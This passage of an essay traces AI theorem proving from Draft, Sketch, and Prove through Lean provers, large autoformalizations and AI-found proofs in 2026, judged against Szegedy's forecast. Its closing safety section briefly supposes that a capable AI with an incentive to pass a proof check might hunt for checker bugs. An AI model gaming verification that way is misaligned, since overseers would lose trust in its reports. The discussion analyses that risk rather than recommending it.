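The human proof of the same problem was correct, but attempts to formalize it failed. It used the common notation (a, b) for the gcd of a and b, and began (21n + 4, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 14n + 3). In one attempt Codex copied this into Isabelle, where (a, b) means an ordered pair. This made the claim false, so no prover could close the gap. Szegedy had warned in 2019 that shifting notation would cause problems for a direct translator. Here, trying many different drafts was enough to avoid the problem.

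The researchers allowed 100 sketches per problem. The table shows the results on the miniF2F test set, including three ablations, each of which removed one part of the method to measure its contribution.

| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Tactics and Sledgehammer alone | 20.9% |
| Thor | 29.9% |
| Thor, trained further on translated problems | 35.2% |
| Full method, drafts by Codex | 35.3% |
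| Full method, drafts by the largest Minerva | 38.9% |
| Full method, human drafts | 39.3% |
| Human drafts, no comments in the sketch | 36.5% |
| No drafts | 34.0% |
| Human drafts, no automated provers | 30.3% |

Minerva's drafts were almost as useful as human ones, yielding one fewer solved problem on the test set. When the researchers doubled the number of sketches, they solved 209 of all 488 miniF2F problems with Minerva's drafts and 203 with human drafts. Each problem had only one human proof, and if Codex could not translate it, further attempts did little good.

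The automated tools alone solved 51 of the 244 test problems. Adding sketches that a language model wrote without an informal proof raised this to 83, and giving the model human-written informal proofs raised it to 96. Most of the gain therefore came from having the model break the problem into steps, rather than from giving it an informal proof to follow.

A flawed draft could still lead to a successful formal proof. Jiang and colleagues read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to formal proofs and found that 29 were correct, 16 had a clear error and five were nonsense that just restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 flawed cases, the provers had proved the statement largely without the draft, and in the other eight, Codex had corrected or skipped the faulty steps.

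Szegedy had also argued that a better prover helps translation, which the experiment with translated statements had left open. The last row of the table bears on this claim. Codex could translate a proof roughly and leave the gaps to automated provers. When the provers were removed, it had to write out every detail itself, and the score fell from 39.3% to 30.3%. Szegedy had predicted this benefit, but in 2022 it came from the first-order provers he had set aside.

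### From Isabelle to Lean

Jiang and colleagues had chosen Isabelle partly because no other proof assistant had a hammer as good as Sledgehammer. Later systems still divided a proof into a plan and gaps to fill, but moved to Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a large language model plan the proof in prose and split the theorem into lemmas in Lean. A smaller model then tries to prove each lemma, and the system joins the pieces into a full proof, which Lean checks. It solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) reached 95.9% with a general-purpose language model not specially trained in formal proof. When a proof fails, the model uses Lean's error messages to repair it or to divide the problem differently.

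Neither system uses Sledgehammer. Language models had become good enough to fill most gaps themselves, with help from Lean's built-in tactics for arithmetic and algebra. Szegedy's dismissal of first-order provers therefore looks premature rather than wrong. The provers were essential in 2022, but three years later a strong language model could do most of their work. His preference for the HOL family held up less well, because much of Isabelle's advantage had come from Sledgehammer, a first-order tool.

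The idea of drafting first has also spread beyond proof assistants. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) applies it to logic questions with a definite answer. A model drafts several independent solutions, a solver discards those that fail, and the system combines the remaining answers.

### Whole theories in the autumn of 2026

Szegedy hoped that autoformalization would one day cover "most of known mathematics" without help from mathematicians. At the start of 2026 that still looked remote. In February, in slides for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, the Topos Institute (2026) called the cost of formalizing the literature by human collaboration "prohibitive". The institute praised AI's progress in 2025 but noted that people had still checked and corrected the translations and spelled out the proofs.

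On September 4 Anthropic released a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its AI, Claude, worked largely on its own for 11 days, and the proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems that Claude proved. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, had only wanted to see whether Claude could make some progress. In *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, Bailey (2026) compared the result with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took more than 20 person-years.

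Claude followed a 1995 account of the original proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. It is enough to prove the theorem for the exponent 4, which is easy, and for odd primes. Claude's argument covers only primes from 17 upwards, but people had already formalized a proof for 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

Kevin Buzzard was the expert best placed to judge this, as he had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a more modern proof. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wrote that mathematically Anthropic's proof "tells us essentially nothing", since he had already been 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right. But he was excited that an AI could formalize thousands of pages of hard mathematics from end to end. He expected machines to start checking new research as it appears and to expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down. He considered his own project unfinished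 because he had also promised to add reusable material to Lean's library and to write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as that whole library.

The classification of finite simple groups was a harder test of Szegedy's hope, because its proof was partly wrong and scattered across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, about 15,000 pages in all. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), mathematicians announced the proof complete in 1983, but it had a gap that wasn't closed until 2004 and took another 1,221 pages. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reported that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, had formalized the whole proof in 24 days and 43.1 million lines. The agents started from a blueprint that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues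 published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Huxiu reports that the work was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

The agents could not simply translate the published arguments, because some of them do not work. Besides many small slips, Axiom counted 34 places where the formal proof had to depart significantly from the literature, about one in every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. According to Huxiu, a 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, and proved a new theorem to get around the problem. Szegedy had thought a strong prover would make this kind of gap-filling possible. Here it happened on a much larger scale than in Draft, Sketch, and Prove,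 but it also took human experts. Buzzard was more guarded about this proof than about Fermat's, because its statement depends on long definitions.

In November Axiom released a formal version of the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes 16 million lines of code that others can import into their own proofs. The Stacks Project suits a machine unusually well because its editors prove every theorem, state every assumption and link each step to the results it uses. The agents therefore rarely had to look for the hidden assumptions that Szegedy worried about.

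Together the three projects make his expectation credible for mathematics that is well documented and important enough to justify the effort, but they do not yet show that it holds for most of the literature. Few papers have had as many expert readers as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem or as much editing as the Stacks Project, and an ordinary paper may contain more errors per page than the classification did. The cost is also unclear, and Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic's 11 days had cost more than his five-year grant.

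Mathematicians are still involved in the process. A library is only useful if its definitions mean what readers think they mean, so Axiom divides its Stacks code into two parts. One holds code that a person has compared with the original text and brought up to the standards of Lean's main library. The other holds code by AI agents that nobody has reviewed in this way, and Axiom is asking volunteers to review it.

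## 2023–2026: The forecast comes due, and plain-language reasoning competes with formal proof

Wu and Szegedy left Google in 2023 to help found Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and have both since left, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Szegedy went on to Morph Labs, where he was chief scientist by September 2025, and then to Math Inc., a start-up that builds AI for formal proof. Wu led xAI's reasoning team until February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* that he resigned a day before Jimmy Ba, another co-founder. Ba had been Wu's doctoral adviser. Wu said that a small team with AI tools could "move mountains", but in August Free Press Journal's *xAI Co-Founder Tony Yuhuai Wu Reportedly Buys ₹670 Crore California Mansion* (2026) named no new employer for him.

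Jiang joined the French company Mistral AI in 2023, before finishing his doctorate. He disliked having to choose between weak open models and closed ones he could not train, and wanted to make the open models as good as the closed ones.

In 2022 Szegedy brought the date of his forecast forward to 2026, The New York Times reported the following year. The newspaper said he was predicting that a computer would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems.

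### Jiang turns to informal reasoning

In December 2024, Jiang had just defended a thesis on formal mathematics but was working on informal reasoning, in which a language model works in ordinary prose and formulas. He wrote an essay to justify the change, mainly to himself, and published it in *Thoughts*, a page of notes on his website.

Jiang's essay begins with his doctoral examination. An examiner asked whether teaching formal mathematics to AI might be futile, since experienced mathematicians work in what Tao calls a "post-rigorous" way, relying on intuition again and supplying rigour when they need it. Jiang asked what stage AI had reached, and the examiners put it somewhere between the intuitive beginner and the student who has learned to be rigorous. He answered that formal mathematics was therefore "the necessary path" to a post-rigorous machine. In the essay he pointed out that this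 answer was flawed because it assumes machines must learn mathematics in the same order as people.

Jiang also doubted the popular argument that models should be able to improve by expert iteration because checking a proof is easier than finding one. His and Wu's prover had improved this way in 2022. But he noted that people often find proofs hundreds of pages long, which would be hopeless if they had to try every combination of steps, so the theoretical gap in difficulty may matter little for the problems people actually work on. There is also much less material for training a model to check proofs than to write them, so checking may be just as hard for a model.

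The second objection applies mainly to informal mathematics, where a model or a person has to do the checking. Jiang still thought that people might at some point have to "bite the bullet" and build a formal system with translation to and from ordinary language, which would be painful but would only have to be done once.

He worked informally anyway for practical reasons. He thought the leading labs would not adopt formal methods while scaling up informal ones kept working, and that a newer general model could make a specialist's research obsolete. Pushing informal methods to their limit might hasten the move to formal tools. If informal methods alone reached superhuman mathematics, he would happily "accept that I was once wrong about the necessity of formality".

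Szegedy stayed with formal proof. In TWIML AI's September 2025 podcast *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, he contrasted the informal reasoning of language models, which is prone to errors and subversion, with reasoning that a formal system can prove correct. He also argued that formal systems would supply the verified data needed to train models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields. The two men agreed that formal tools were valuable but differed over whether to start with them.

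### From olympiad golds to open problems

Plain-language reasoning had just produced its best result. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold-medal score. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* calls that summer the tipping point. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their solutions in ordinary language, and people graded them. A year earlier, AlphaProof had relied on the formal language Lean to reach a silver-medal score.

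Mathematicians who used such models in research had to do the checking themselves. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA tried to prove that an optimization method from 1983 always converges. ChatGPT repeatedly gave him incorrect proofs that contained useful steps, and he fed the correct parts back to it. After about 12 hours he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he told Quanta Magazine. His checking made up for the weakness that Jiang had described.

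In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team also tested formal search on open problems. It ran a system in Lean on 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and the system settled nine. People supplied the problems, but formal checking guided the discovery, because the system could use Lean to check whether an attempt had worked. The success rate was low, but no mathematician had to read the failed attempts the way Ryu had.

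The same team had formalized 492 open conjectures about integer sequences in Lean. Tom Adamczewski used these to build a test for general-purpose language models. The test accepts only a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. In August, Adamczewski (2026) reported in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* that the best model had settled 147 of them, or 30%. The conjectures may well be easier than Erdős's problems, so the two rates are hard to compare. Still, settling open questions formally no longer required a model specialized in proving theorems.

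In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that an AI model had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, which are rules that send each point of space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near a point. The conjecture said that if this number is the same nonzero value everywhere, the map is reversible, so no two points land in the same place. The AI's map has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place.

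Someone had checked the example in Lean by the next morning, but this only certified a kind of counterexample that anyone with a computer algebra program can confirm. The problem had also come from a human, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who suggested it to Alpöge. Kevin Buzzard thought the result showed that language models could become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had predicted, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

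In July, Buzzard also said that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible nonsense. This was reasonable at the time, since in May Nature had put the limit for AI proofs at three or four pages.

On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) summarized the company's account in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 in the release, the model had solved 63% completely and special cases of another 27%. An average result took three hours of computing, which the three authors very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

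One of the papers, 199 pages long, concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that these zeros all have real part exactly 1/2. Until October, nobody had excluded them from a strip of any fixed width. The paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. As a result, the standard estimate for the number of primes below *x* is wrong by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). Riemann's conjecture would reduce this bound to roughly *x*^(1/2). Human experts have since worked through the proof, and one called the implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

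Sources differ on how much of the release came with Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for 42%, Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the papers had some code, and Quanta Magazine reported formal proofs for about a third of the results. The figures probably differ partly because some sources counted problems and others counted papers or finished formalizations. On any of these counts, most of the results had no formal proof on release, which suggests that the model did not find them through Lean. Lean still mattered after the release. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

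According to a report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), people chose the problems and wrote the prompts, and a single prompt was enough for most results. The zeta function paper was an exception and did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

**The Riemann hypothesis.** On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves the hypothesis. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reported that he had compiled all 175,187 files and then run a second, independently written checker on the proof, with no errors. Five days after the release he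 was also checking a much shorter version.

Alpöge worked with Claude for months, steering the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His account of the discovery is about mathematical ideas, so formal search should not be credited with finding the proof. But the argument was too long for anyone to trust without a machine check, which made Lean indispensable here, whereas it had been only a convenience for the Jacobian counterexample.

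### Was Szegedy right about 2026?

If the forecast means solving problems that the best human mathematicians could not, it came true a few weeks before its deadline, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for 167 years. A week earlier, forecasters had still put the date at 2035, according to a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

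For the Riemann hypothesis, it is fair to point out that Alpöge is himself an expert and that the credit belongs to a team. That does not explain the October results, most of which needed little human help. The model failed on about nine-tenths of the problems it was given, but these were open problems that no one had solved before.

The forecast looks weaker if it means doing all of a mathematician's work. In July, Buzzard objected that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the ones they ask are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He pointed out that the great conjectures are named after the people who posed them. The mathematician Lauren Williams made much the same point in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). She said a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but scientists have to work out which questions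 are fruitful, and AI had not yet mastered this.

Some evidence on this comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by a kind of evolution. In late 2025 five mathematicians used it to look for extreme examples in a well-studied family of networks. It produced a short program, and when they worked out what the program did, they found high-dimensional cubes that nobody had noticed in 50 years. AlphaEvolve had found the cubes without being asked to, but it was the mathematicians who recognized them as interesting.

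An objection about asking questions could be out of date in a year, as Buzzard's remark about 150-page proofs was in three months. Other mathematicians raise objections that proving more theorems would not answer. Collas (2026) argued in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were always its residue. By that standard, a proof that nobody understands achieves very little. Bessis (2026) took a similar view in *The fall of the theorem economy*, and suggested that AI could destroy mathematics while barely touching it.

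In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and reject the word "proof". They hold that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. This seems too strict. Mathematicians accepted the classification of finite simple groups for years, although Quanta Magazine describes it as an effort that no human had fully understood. It is also unclear whether understanding will remain a human job. Rubinstein is writing a readable guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. By its second day, the draft had reached 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

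Some of the resistance is about who decides what mathematical work gets done. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was dismissive of this objection and imagined G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan. But he too wanted to keep human understanding central, partly because people who understood the ideas in the 372 solutions could do new things with them.

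Szegedy's forecast, at least as the Times reported it, was about solving problems, and on that wording he was right. But he was wrong about how it would happen. In 2019 he expected the machine to develop within a formal system, and most of the discoveries of 2025 and 2026 came from models that reason in ordinary language.

### Jiang returns to formal proof

Jiang soon returned to formal mathematics. In September 2025, nine months after his essay, Jiang (2025) announced in *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI* that Mistral was setting up a formal mathematics team. Its members included Jason Rute, who had welcomed the 2022 translation paper on the Lean forum. The team planned to build a single model that would work as a prover, an autoformalizer and a proof-writing agent.

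In July 2026 Mistral AI released a free model that writes Lean, described in *Leanstral 1.5* (2026). It learned by trial and error in two settings. In one, it received a theorem, tried to prove or disprove it, and revised each failed attempt using Lean's error messages. In the other, it worked as a programmer would, editing files and running commands until a larger piece of formal mathematics was complete.

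Leanstral 1.5 solved every problem in miniF2F, the benchmark from the 2022 papers. It also solved 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, at about $4 each. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved seven fewer, at an estimated $300 or more each. On 100 doctoral-level problems in abstract algebra, Leanstral solved only 34, still the best result at the time.

The results at different token limits are the most relevant to Jiang's essay. Leanstral solved 44 of the Putnam problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, 493 with 1 million, and 587 with 4 million. Jiang had doubted that a model could benefit from generating more text when it could not check its own work reliably, but Leanstral did benefit when Lean checked its work.

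Szegedy's companies worked mainly on existing theorems. Morph Labs autoformalized a proof that the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers, is true in almost all cases. In September 2025 Math Inc. announced that its agent, Gauss, had formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks. Tao and Alex Kontorovich had set this as a challenge in January 2024. Gauss still needed experts to write out the argument in prose.

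Formalization has since become much faster. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic said in November that it could now formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, a task that had taken 11 days in September. Jiang had predicted that the big labs would turn to formal tools once these became the easiest option, and that is roughly what happened. He was wrong to call formality the necessary path, since informal reasoning was enough to find a great many proofs, but nobody has found a substitute for formal verification in confirming that a very long proof is right.

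### What formal proof offers AI safety

Szegedy and Jiang also see formal proof as a way to make AI safe. Szegedy called it a robust path to safety in the 2025 podcast, and Jiang's conference biography, *Albert Qiaochu Jiang*, lists "superintelligence safe and aligned by design" as one of his aims. If an AI writes a program to control a machine and supplies a formal proof that the program meets its specification, engineers don't have to trust the AI or understand how it works, as long as they trust the proof checker and the specification.

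The usual objection is that a proof covers only what somebody has specified. A programmer can state precisely that a sorting program must return its list in order, but nobody knows how to do the same for the requirement that an AI not deceive or harm people. A proof about a poor approximation of that requirement could give false confidence.

Mistral ran into a small version of the problem when it used Leanstral to look for bugs in 57 public code repositories. One tool translated the code into Lean. Leanstral then inferred what properties the programmers had intended the code to have, and tried to prove each property or its negation. It flagged 47 violated properties, but only 11 pointed to genuine bugs. In many of the other 36 cases, the model had presumably inferred the wrong requirement. The 11 were still useful, and five of them were new. Ordinary testing would probably have missed one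 in which a number-decoding function added 1 to the largest value it could hold, which crashed the program or silently corrupted the result.

The checker can also be wrong. As Buzzard mentions on Xena, Lean had a bug in its core in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. A capable AI with an incentive to pass the check might look for another. Running a second, independent checker, as Rubinstein did, reduces this risk a good deal, but there is no comparable remedy for a bad specification.

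Yudkowsky worries that the same methods will make AI more capable. He argued after the Riemann proof that they should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. Szegedy's case for formal proof is open to this objection, because he wants verified data both to train models that surpass human scientists and to make their reasoning trustworthy. A lab could use the data to train such models long before anyone knows how to write the specifications needed for trustworthy reasoning.
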